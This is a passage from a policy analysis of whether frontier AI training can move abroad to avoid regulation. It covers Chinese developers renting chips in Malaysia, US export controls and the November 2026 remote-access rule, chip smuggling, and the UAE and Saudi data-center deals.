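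The Chinese case shows that large developers will train abroad when a rule makes training at home much harder, and that they can arrange it within months. It also shows that a host may permit the work without checking what its customers are training. It does not show that a host would accept a run that other governments had banned as dangerous, because nobody asked Malaysia to accept one.

It also does not show who could stop such a run. If the United States wrote the safety rule, it could use its control over chips against both the developer and the host. A European country that capped training would have much less leverage over a data center in Johor.

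One Chinese rule kept some training in China. Industry insiders told the *Financial Times* that technology companies may not send private data out of the country, so when a Chinese client wants a model customized with its own data, the training has to take place in China. Although these companies had access to better chips abroad, they had to do this work on the chips they could get in China.

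## Whether export controls can follow the chips

ByteDance and Alibaba could train in Malaysia only because Nvidia's chips were there, and the United States claims authority over those chips wherever they go. The claim covers a chip that a Taiwanese factory made and a Singaporean company installed in Johor. If the US government can enforce this claim, a permissive country cannot offer frontier training as freely as Mexico offers stem-cell treatments, because officials in Washington would have some control over what its data centers do.

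### Why one country has a say over chips made in another

Very few companies can make an AI chip. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, design most of the leading ones, using American software from companies such as Synopsys and Cadence. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. It prints their finest patterns with machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and buys other essential equipment from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The fast memory beside the processor comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

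A country's export law normally covers goods that leave its territory, but the US foreign direct product rule extends American law to some goods that foreign companies make abroad. The rule applies only if the maker used listed American technology or software, or a factory whose major equipment comes from such technology. The goods must also be going to a destination, company or use that the rule names. The seller then needs an American licence, even if no American takes part in the sale. TSMC's advanced factories all contain American equipment, so practically every leading AI chip meets the manufacturing condition. A foreign-made chip also stays under American rules after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign-made server, according to National Law Review (2026).

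In 2020 the US government extended the rule to chips made for Huawei, and TSMC stopped taking orders from Huawei, which had been one of its largest customers. But a factory can only refuse customers it recognizes. In 2024 researchers took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC-made chip inside. TSMC then cut off Sophgo, a Chinese design company that had ordered a matching chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which required factories to check their customers more carefully.

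Washington also needs other governments' help to keep China from building a rival supply chain. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that senators have proposed compelling allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers.

### From selling chips to renting them out

BIS first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Its limits depended partly on how fast chips could exchange data, so Nvidia reduced that speed and sold China modified chips called the A800 and H800. In October 2023 BIS replaced the speed limit with limits based on computing power and computing power per unit of chip area. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop middlemen, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). The same rule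 covered chips shipped anywhere in the world "for an entity" based in China. In December 2024 BIS targeted China's own chip industry by restricting the fast memory that AI chips need and adding two more foreign direct product rules.

None of these rules clearly covered a Chinese company that rented chips in a third country. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider ships nothing to the customer.

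### The Diffusion Rule, which nobody enforced

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country and sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none. Every other country got a quota of about 790 million TPP (total processing performance, a measure of computing power) through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compared this to the Allied rationing system of the First World War. A company in a middle-tier country could get more than six times the national quota if it met American security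 conditions.

The rule also limited where American cloud companies could put their chips. A company that wanted a single authorization to build worldwide had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States and at least three-quarters in the United States and allied countries combined. It could place no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 in Malaysia. That is about half of what the example run, which is the size of Grok 4's, needs to finish in 100 days, but more than twice the 29,000 needed for 10^26 FLOP.

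The Diffusion Rule controlled some model weights as well as chips. It covered the weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more, unless the developer had published them, and BIS would normally refuse licences to send them outside the allied group. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) describes a foreign direct product rule that extended this control to weights produced abroad on American-controlled equipment. A developer that trained such a model in Johor could have needed an American licence to send its weights to a third country. It could still have brought them into the United States, because that is an import, not an export.

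Companies were due to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule from May 15, 2025, but days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration left only a warning about renting out chips. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS told suppliers that providing chips to data centers that trained models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for possible military use. Offshore training grew for another 18 months.

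### The rule in force since November 19, 2026

BIS published the replacement in mid-November 2026, days after the Megaspeed reports forced out Nvidia's chief executive. It relied on a 2018 export control law to skip the usual advance consultation, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The rule took effect on November 19, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027.

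Anyone who sends advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data center in any country outside the United States now needs a licence if they know that the data center provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or another listed country. The list covers Macau and more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. A Singaporean subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in China. BIS will decide applications case by case.

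BIS tried to anticipate several ways around the limit. It adds up the computing power of data centers that share work as one system, even if their only link is digital. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also covers computing for a customer outside China that is training models for a Chinese company. If an operator later starts serving Chinese companies above the limit, that change needs a licence. This applies even to an owner who had nothing to do with the original shipment, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

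Chip sellers have to find out who their customers' customers are. Nvidia, for example, must obtain a data center's records of its checks on its clients, including who owns or controls them. If the data center can't or won't provide those records, the law presumes that the seller knows about a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises lenders to check borrowers' customers too.

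The rule exempts systems used only to recommend products or content, if the supplier reports them to BIS. ByteDance could presumably use the exemption for TikTok's video recommendations, but not to train a chatbot, because the exemption excludes anything that generates new content.

Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences now, regardless of the data center's customers, because BIS thinks smugglers are more likely to divert chips there. BIS separately requires licences for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

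American developers face few of these limits. A recipient in one of the five countries needs no licence if it or its ultimate parent is based in the United States and the supplier reports each month. The 12 million TPP threshold doesn't apply to an American company training its own model. The rule also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its control on weights and its requirement to keep half of computing power at home. An American developer therefore has more freedom to train abroad than the Biden administration planned to allow, unless the president intervenes against that particular company.

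### What 12 million TPP allows

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them, or 95 servers of eight, exceed the threshold, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates. They would draw about one megawatt. At 40% of their peak speed they would perform

758 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP a second.

A run of 10^26 FLOP would take them about ten and a half years. Training with 8-bit numbers would cut that to a little over five years, which is still longer than any developer would wait for a frontier model.

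It is less clear whether the four engineers' rental in Malaysia would exceed the threshold, because nobody has reported which Nvidia chips the 300 servers contained. If they held 2,400 H100s, the total was 38 million TPP, more than three times the limit. In that case, the operator would now need a licence, or the team would have to use 94 servers and wait about three times as long for its results. If they held 2,400 A100s, the H100's predecessor, with a TPP of 4,992 each, the total was 11.98 million, just under the limit. The larger deals are far over it.

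| Computing power | Total TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian rental, if its 300 servers held A100s | 11.98 million | Just under 1 |
| Malaysian rental, if they held H100s | 38 million | 3.2 |
| 29,000 H100s, enough for 10^26 FLOP in 100 days | 459 million | 38 |
| The 249 Nvidia systems that Speedmatrix ordered, probably for Alibaba | 968 million | 81 |
| ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s in Malaysia | 1.3 billion | 108 |
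| 146,000 H100s, enough for a run the size of Grok 4's in 100 days | 2.3 billion | 193 |

The limit is strict by recent standards. The Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit. But that allowance applied to each buyer's imports, while the new limit applies to what a data center provides to companies from the listed countries.

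Developers can still train smaller models without exceeding the BIS threshold. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said it used about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s for the final training of V3, one of the strongest openly available models when it came out in December 2024. An H800 has the same peak speed as an H100, so 758 of them would take about five months to do that work. DeepSeek's figure leaves out its earlier experiments, but developers can run those at several unconnected sites. Training a model to a fixed standard also takes less computing power every year, so developers will be able to train better models below the threshold if BIS never lowers it.

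A developer might also try to divide a large run by renting 750 H100s from each of 40 operators. Every site would stay under the limit, and together they would have enough chips for 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Once the developer connected them for a single training run, they would become linked data centers and exceed the limit about 40 times over. Each operator, however, might know only about its own rental and not the other 39. Renting this way would be slower and more awkward than ByteDance's plan to use a single provider.

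The limit does not apply inside the United States because the chips have not left the country. A Chinese company could in principle rent more than 758 H100s in a Texas data center without triggering it.

### Whether BIS can regulate a rental

BIS now says that some offshore rentals were illegal all along. It argues that the 2023 restriction on chips "for an entity" based in China covered data centers where a Chinese company bought the chips or remotely used more than half of the computing power. It has invited companies that broke this rule to report themselves. If ByteDance was to take most of the capacity at its planned site, the deal would have needed a licence on this reading, although Nvidia considered it legal. *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Nvidia told operators in early November that at least 51% of their business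 must come from non-Chinese companies, which would keep them within the 50% limit.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable". BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over remote access to chips. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. A company challenging the new rule could argue that BIS would not have needed the bill if it already had that power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition an existing data center would violate by continuing to operate without a licence after the 90 days.

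The legal case for export controls is stronger for new sales than for chips already in data centers. BIS has long restricted exports according to how the buyer will use them, and requiring a licence to ship Nvidia servers to Johor fits that practice. Telling a Malaysian company that it may not rent out servers it bought legally two years ago goes much further, especially if no American takes part in the rental. However, courts have limited power to review export controls, so a challenge to either kind of restriction could fail before a judge decided whether it was lawful.

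Operators may comply even if the legal basis is weak. Morrison Foerster notes that a data center without a licence will "face future export restrictions", which a company that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips needs to avoid. Operators would have less reason to comply if they or their government didn't mind losing future supplies. Their existing chips would keep working, and a training run needs them for about 100 days.

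### Staff, and the will to use them

In the mid-2020s BIS had a budget of about $190 million a year to control every kind of sensitive technology, and one officer abroad to cover Southeast Asia and Australia. Megaspeed alone bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips. The new rule partly makes up for this by making sellers do the checking. A seller could have connected Speedmatrix to Alibaba by checking ownership records, since reporters did so from company filings. A front company with no recorded Chinese owner would be harder to catch.

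The Megaspeed case moved slowly even after officials became suspicious. According to The Korea Times, the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. The department added Megaspeed to the Entity List 17 months later. A developer could have completed several 100-day training runs on the company's chips in those 17 months.

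Understaffing was probably not the only cause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. BIS (2026) described the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. A president who wanted better relations with China could grant licences generously without changing the rule.

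### Smuggled chips

The rule does little against chips that have already been smuggled. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, about 870 times the number the threshold allows one data center to provide. These chips are spread among many buyers, but a single developer with all of them could complete 22 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Even the low end of the estimate, 290,000, is enough that Chinese developers don't depend entirely on renting.

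Smuggling has also continued with newer hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's B300s, which have more than three times the TPP of an H100, recently turned up in a data center used by the state-owned China Telecom. Singapore has investigated whether Megaspeed made false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia and then possibly elsewhere.

Requiring licences for the five countries should make these routes harder to use. Smugglers can move to other countries, as they did after 2023, though BIS can add those to the list. Closing the legal rental market may also make smuggling more profitable, since a company that can no longer rent in Johor has more reason to pay a premium for smuggled chips. Senators have proposed that the Commerce Department track chips after sale, which would be more useful than another list of countries because it would help officials find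 chips that have already left the legal market.

### H200s sold openly

The US government has itself loosened the ban on sales to China. Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse applications to sell chips to China. It now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 (BIS, 2026). Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and more memory, falls under this limit, but the newer B200 and B300 do not. The November rule kept this exception, according to Katten.

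The two policies are inconsistent. A Chinese company can now rent 758 H200s in Johor only if the data center has a licence, and American officials could later cut off the operator's supplies. Yet BIS might approve the sale of the same chips to that company in China, where American officials would have almost no control over them afterwards. A developer that received 29,000 H200s could train a model with 10^26 FLOP in China in 100 days.

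The effect depends on how many chips Washington approves and how many China lets in. In February 2026 Nvidia told investors that Washington had approved small quantities of H200s for Chinese customers, but that the company had earned no revenue from them yet and did not know whether China would allow the imports. China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so it may restrict these sales even where Washington allows them.

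### Chips made in China

Export controls can't follow chips that don't depend on American suppliers. Huawei designs China's leading AI processors, the Ascend series, and China's SMIC manufactures them without ASML's most advanced machines. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all of them would go to Chinese companies. Bloomberg reported later that year that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Each has roughly four-fifths the speed of an H100, so together they would equal about 480,000 H100s, or about 3% of Stanford's estimate of the world's AI computing capacity. Huawei may not meet that target, and its output also depends on the fast memory that BIS restricted in December 2024.

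China can nevertheless assemble a large cluster of its own chips. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents. If the chips reach 40% of their peak performance, that is enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in about 36 days, or to repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in six months. They may fall short of that because developers have much less experience training on Huawei's chips and software than on Nvidia's.

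A developer that moved to a permissive country could use Huawei chips only if Huawei had some to spare for foreign customers. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that a local project would install 3,000 Huawei Ascend units by 2026, and her office withdrew the remarks a day later. BIS had just warned that using Ascend chips "risks violating" American export rules, because it believed Huawei had probably made them with American technology. Malaysia had far more to gain from Nvidia than from Huawei. A country already under American sanctions would have less to lose by buying from Huawei, but it would have to persuade Huawei to sell it chips that Chinese companies also want.

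## What the Gulf data-center deals show

American control over chips suggests that training can move to another country, but only with the agreement of the state that supplies the chips. This view falls between the fear that strict rules will push training abroad and the claim that developers cannot leave. The Persian Gulf is the best place to test it. In May 2025 President Trump announced deals with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia under which American companies would help build AI data centers there, including a campus several times larger than any now operating.

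### Arguments for and against building there

Supporters of the deals want other countries to build their AI industries on American chips and models. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, argued that if Washington refused to sell, the Gulf would buy from China instead. He also played down the risk of smuggling. A rack of Nvidia's newest chips weighs about two tons, and he said an inspector could visit a data center and count the racks.

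The Gulf also has electricity and money, which American developers are short of. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reports that state-backed companies in the UAE plan power stations, power lines and much of the demand together, while an American project may wait years in a queue. Two of those companies are building a one-gigawatt gas plant for data centers. A $6.1 billion solar and battery project should supply another gigawatt day and night from 2027. Gulf sovereign wealth funds can also help pay for the data centers.

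Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, foresees developers competing to exploit the Gulf's cheap energy. If one developer can get a gigawatt in Abu Dhabi years sooner than in Virginia, its rivals have to find power as quickly or fall behind. Each company's decision would make sense by itself, and together these decisions would move a good part of the industry to the Gulf without any safety rule pushing it there.

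At least one developer has had the same worry. In July 2025 WIRED published a message to staff in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why the company would now seek Gulf investment and restated its opposition to large training clusters in the Middle East. He argued that authoritarian governments could use such clusters to gain power over democracies. MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund that also invested in Stargate, later helped lead a funding round that Anthropic announced in February 2026. Such an investment gives the investor a chance to ask the developer to train in the Gulf, though it does not oblige the developer to do so.

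The fullest list of the dangers is in *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), from Brookings, a Washington research institute. The paper opens a nine-month project on where to build. A thief or spy who got into a frontier data center would find chips, training data, software and model weights in one place. The host government could compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates. If much of the American industry came to depend on sites abroad, the hosts could use that as leverage in a dispute, and moving out would be slow and costly. The paper treats these dangers as reasons to decide which work may go to which country, not to keep everything at home. Google, which may build in the UAE, helps fund the project through its philanthropic arm.

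### What the governments and companies agreed

The UAE-US AI Campus is a plan for 5 gigawatts of data centers, about five times the power of Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana. The original design put the whole campus on 10 square miles of Abu Dhabi. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, builds the campus, and American companies help operate it. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

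The UAE does not choose the customers freely. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the two governments reserved the computing power for America's largest cloud companies and "approved cloud service providers". They also promised stricter checks on who was using it and measures to stop anyone diverting the chips.

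The UAE made two larger promises in return for American technology. Reuters reports that the country agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States. The White House described the investment as a commitment to build or finance American data centers at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. G42 had already begun to cut its own ties with China before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. It said it had sold its Chinese investments, and it was removing Huawei equipment.

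The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that will cost $30 billion, a thousand times what Preventive has raised. G42 is building it, OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, and Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are partners. The companies planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. The National describes the rest of the campus as still only planned.

Saudi Arabia's counterpart to G42 is Humain, which is owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund and launched the same week in May 2025. It agreed to buy chips from Nvidia and AMD, and discussed building about 6 gigawatts of data centers by 2034. In November 2025 it announced a 500-megawatt site with Elon Musk's xAI.

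The US government released the chips slowly. According to Bloomberg, the Commerce Department approved the first sales under the UAE agreement in October 2025, after the Emiratis had made firm plans for their American investments. Those approvals went to American companies, not G42. In November 2025 the department let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. That is about 87,500 H100-equivalents each, close to the size of the cluster ByteDance planned in Malaysia.

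The order of events supports the third view. The two presidents unveiled the campus in May, but the companies could not fill it until the Commerce Department was satisfied.

### Who may receive chips without a licence

American rules now treat the UAE as a close partner in most respects and as a special case for AI chips. In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS took the country off two lists of places that raise concerns about missiles and chemical or biological weapons. It moved the UAE into a group that includes Britain and Japan. The change took effect on July 10, 2026, during a year in which the UAE had helped the United States against Iran. But BIS kept the licence requirement for advanced AI chips and exempted only these buyers:

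- Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until April 6, 2027.

By that date G42, the UAE's leading AI developer, and Core42 must either become "U.S. companies" or apply for U.S. approval to keep buying chips freely. BIS also promised to look favorably on applications involving MGX.

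Anthropic is not on the list, so it would have to apply for a licence before shipping its own chips to Abu Dhabi, though it might rent capacity there from Amazon or Google. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide such a request, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. Anthropic would not need a licence to send the same chips to Malaysia, where the November 2026 rule exempts all American companies.

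That November rule changed the Emirati arrangement little. Holland & Knight lists the licence requirement for the UAE among the new ones, but BIS had already kept it in July. The new worldwide limit on serving Chinese companies applies in Abu Dhabi. BIS said in July that approved buyers must still obey its restrictions on how customers use the chips, and the new limit is one of them. G42 can therefore receive GB300s without a licence only if the data center that houses them provides Chinese companies with no more computing power than about 758 H100s.

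Saudi Arabia is not on the Emirati list. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule restored licence requirements for countries in three older groups, one of which covers missile technology. Saudi Arabia has long been in that group, so Humain still needs licences unless BIS has changed the country's status.

### Iranian strikes, and a plan to spread out

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. On March 1, according to Brookings, drones damaged three Amazon data centers, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused more damage. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work.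 In September Amazon was still reporting disruption to its cloud services in the region.

In April Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target. It included a map of the site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed to Reuters that the map showed the correct location, which had not been public. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has also attacked.

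Emirati officials began to rethink the campus soon after the attacks started. Four of the six people familiar with the plans who spoke to Reuters said the campus would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were considering interceptors for drones and missiles, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and spare power and cooling systems. They might put some facilities underground and those holding the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Reuters could not establish how close they were to a decision or what the changes would cost. G42 said that work was going as planned and that it continually reviewed the details.

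The threat has continued since the fighting stopped. In October Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards, warned that AI facilities across the region could become targets if the war resumed. Brookings doubts that hardened buildings and air defenses would reliably stop a long campaign by cheap drones, which could also hit the power supply.

A model in training could survive an attack because developers save copies of the weights throughout a run, and a one-terabyte copy can leave the country in hours. The developer would lose the work done since the last copy, but finding tens of thousands of other chips to continue would be the bigger problem. A site that may lose power without warning is therefore a poor choice for a long run. Inference suffers less because a company can send its users' requests to another data center, although answers would take a little longer.

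Spreading the campus out would also make it less suitable for the largest training runs. Each site would need its own grid connection, backup generators and cooling, and The National notes that splitting clusters can reduce performance. Google and OpenAI have trained models across several sites, so developers could still use a dispersed campus for such runs despite these drawbacks.

### Whether the first 200 megawatts have opened

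The first phase had probably not opened by the middle of November 2026. In September an industry executive and another person told Reuters that the developers would continue with it and add some protection against air attack. The National wrote in late October that its progress was unclear. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?* describes the first 200 megawatts as almost finished. It also quotes an executive of a state AI company, who had an obvious interest in reassuring customers, as saying that work "never stopped" during the war.

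On November 17 a press release in IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026) still described the first phase as "supposed to be live this year". The source is weak, but a promoter would have little reason to leave out an opening.

### What could be trained there

The site will be large enough for frontier training when it opens. Epoch AI expected it to have 250,000 H100-equivalents by December. That fits a 200-megawatt site with about 100,000 GB300s, at roughly two kilowatts per chip including cooling and networking. At 40% of their peak speed, the chips would perform

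250,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 9.9 × 10^19 FLOP a second,

and a run the size of Grok 4's, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would take about 58 days. Since the computation in frontier runs has been growing about fivefold a year, the table also gives the time for a run five times as large, which is where the trend would put the frontier about a year after Grok 4. The last row assumes that the builders fill the whole gigawatt with the same kind of chip.

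| Computing power | H100-equivalents | Run the size of Grok 4's | Run five times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 GB300s, the 2025 licence for G42 and for Humain | 87,500 | 5.5 months | More than 2 years |
| First 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE | 250,000 | 2 months | 10 months |
| Full gigawatt of Stargate UAE | 1.25 million | 12 days | 2 months |

The first phase could easily have trained the largest known model of 2025, but a developer using it alone would need most of a year for a run of the size the trend implies for 2026. The full gigawatt could handle such a run in two months. By the time the full site is finished, frontier runs will have grown again, and OpenAI will have larger sites in the United States.

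Electricity supply should not stop the UAE from completing the first gigawatt. At full load it would use about 8.8 terawatt-hours a year, or 5% of the 173 terawatt-hours the country consumed in 2025. That is almost three times what all the country's data centers use today. The full 5 gigawatts would raise national consumption by a quarter, which is why the state is building power stations before the customers arrive.

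### What the companies say they will run

Most official descriptions of the deals are about inference. The Commerce Department said American cloud companies could use the campus to offer "latency-friendly services" to the nearly half of the world's population living within 2,000 miles. Short delays in reaching users help with inference but not with training. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the finished Stargate cluster would be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models.

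Deals with customers suggest the same conclusion. Microsoft wrote in November 2025 that it was using its chips in the UAE to provide access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, as well as its own. UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the state oil company ADNOC agreed with G42 and OpenAI in November 2026 to use OpenAI's models in planning oil production and sales. A week earlier, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had presented AI services as a possible Emirati export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

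None of this rules out training. The chips that serve users can also train models, so an operator with spare capacity could switch part of a cluster to training. Neither the Commerce Department's announcement nor the July rule forbids a company on the approved list to train there. The Gulf deals have made frontier training possible in the region, though the companies have so far talked about using the data centers for other purposes.

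Servers need a model's weights to run inference, so a company that serves its best model from Abu Dhabi must keep a copy of its most valuable file there. The theft risk that Brookings describes therefore exists even if no training takes place in the Gulf.

### Emirati and Saudi models

Gulf institutions do train or adapt models of their own, and headlines about "Emirati AI" can make these sound like frontier work. The models are far smaller. Falcon 180B, which a government research institute in Abu Dhabi released in 2023, has 180 billion weights and learned from 3.5 trillion word-pieces. By the usual estimate of six FLOP per weight per word-piece, training it took

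6 × 180 × 10^9 × 3.5 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP,

or less than a hundredth of Grok 4's total. ADNOC's own system, ENERGYai, uses a language model with 70 billion weights, and draws on 50 years of company data. That may make it very useful to an oil company, but it does not make it a frontier model. Humain's Arabic chatbot, which it launched in 2025, ran on a model with 34 billion weights.

Some of the work was done outside the Gulf. In 2023, G42's subsidiary Inception and its partners trained Jais, an Arabic model, in the United States, where the chips were. They used a supercomputer in Santa Clara, California, that G42 had paid the American chipmaker Cerebras to build. Two years later, and four months after the UAE's promise on China, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. A government that gives up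 Chinese suppliers and partners can still use Chinese models, and export controls on chips don't prevent this.

A country that trains its own small models gains staff and experience that would help it host larger training runs. But OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models are the relevant ones for judging whether developers might escape a rule on frontier training.

### Whether any of this is arbitrage

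Regulatory arbitrage requires a rule that the developer wants to avoid, and the published reasons for the Gulf deals do not include avoiding an AI safety rule. The Commerce Department emphasized nearness to customers. OpenAI spoke of helping the UAE achieve its AI vision. Brookings lists cheap energy, Gulf capital and "permissive siting regulation". Press statements alone cannot establish executives' motives, because companies would be unlikely to announce that they were avoiding a safety rule. The public learned of Preventive's reported search for a host country only because reporters saw its correspondence.

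The dates are better evidence of whether OpenAI was escaping American rules. It agreed to Stargate UAE in May 2025, before the governors of California and New York had signed their laws on frontier developers, so there was no American limit on training to escape. OpenAI was also spending far more in Texas than in Abu Dhabi, and a company fleeing American rules would have spent more in Abu Dhabi.

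Permissive siting rules are the closest thing to regulatory arbitrage in the deals. A developer that builds in Abu Dhabi because an American county refuses a permit has moved to a place that allows what another restricts. The race for cheap energy that Winter-Levy describes would work in much the same way. But siting rules protect neighbors and the electricity grid, and the developer could usually build in another American county instead. Still, the deals show that developers will consider sites 7,000 miles away to finish a building sooner, which makes it more plausible that they would do so to avoid a ban.

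The strongest point against calling the Gulf deals arbitrage is that the US government arranged them. The American president announced the campus alongside the Emirati president, and American officials wrote the list of who could receive chips. John Zhang, by contrast, took an embryo to Mexico without the FDA's agreement.

That list could still help a developer evade a rule later. If California capped the size of training runs, or Congress did so over the president's objections, OpenAI would not need to ask BIS before sending chips to Abu Dhabi, because BIS has already exempted it. The third view holds that developers can move only if the US government agrees, and here it has already agreed for eight of the largest American technology companies. That agreement would last until the government withdrew it, which a president who opposed the cap would not want to do.

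Four months after BIS published the exemptions, Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centers abroad. A developer that planned to rely on the Gulf would have to consider that US policy could change under the next administration, or soon under this one.

### How free the host is

Abu Dhabi could decide next year to let clinics transfer edited embryos. Its health department would not need any foreign government's consent, and the clinics could accept any patient who paid. Scientists and foreign newspapers would object, and the emirate might care about its reputation, but nobody could stop the clinics from getting equipment such as incubators, which they could buy from several countries.

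The UAE is in a much weaker position with frontier training. It can supply land, power and money, but American officials decide which companies get chips, and G42's exemption will lapse next April unless BIS acts or the company becomes American. The UAE also relies on the United States for its defense, and American troops are stationed near the Stargate site. A ruler who let a developer train a model there in defiance of Washington would risk losing that protection as well as future chips.

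The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also begun to threaten host countries directly. In the summary of its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it promises to watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the limit on Chinese customers. Possible penalties include restrictions on imports from the country, new licence requirements for chips and a worse status under export law. The UAE gained its better status only in July. The threat concerns one rule about China, but Washington could make the same threat on behalf of a safety rule if it had one it wanted to enforce abroad.

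The dependence is mutual. Once OpenAI serves half a continent from Abu Dhabi, the Emirati government could hurt it badly by cutting the power, and Brookings expects host countries to gain this kind of leverage over American companies. MGX owns part of OpenAI, and Emirati money is paying for data centers in the United States. Chips already delivered will also keep working if Washington stops sending more. G42 could finish a 100-day training run on them while the two governments argued, although OpenAI and Oracle, which are due to operate the cluster, could hardly take part.

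Under these deals, the UAE is more like a franchisee than a country that hosts clinics for banned treatments, though it has its own money and some bargaining power. It can refuse American work, as India refused foreign surrogacy clients, but it cannot easily accept work that the US government has forbidden.

### If the Gulf had another chip supplier

Buying from AMD or Cerebras as well as Nvidia gets a Gulf state a better price but does not free it from American export controls, since all three are American companies. A chip factory in Abu Dhabi would not help much either if it used American machines, because the foreign direct product rule would cover its chips. To escape the controls, the state would need a supplier that can do without American technology or is willing to defy American law, which at present means Huawei.

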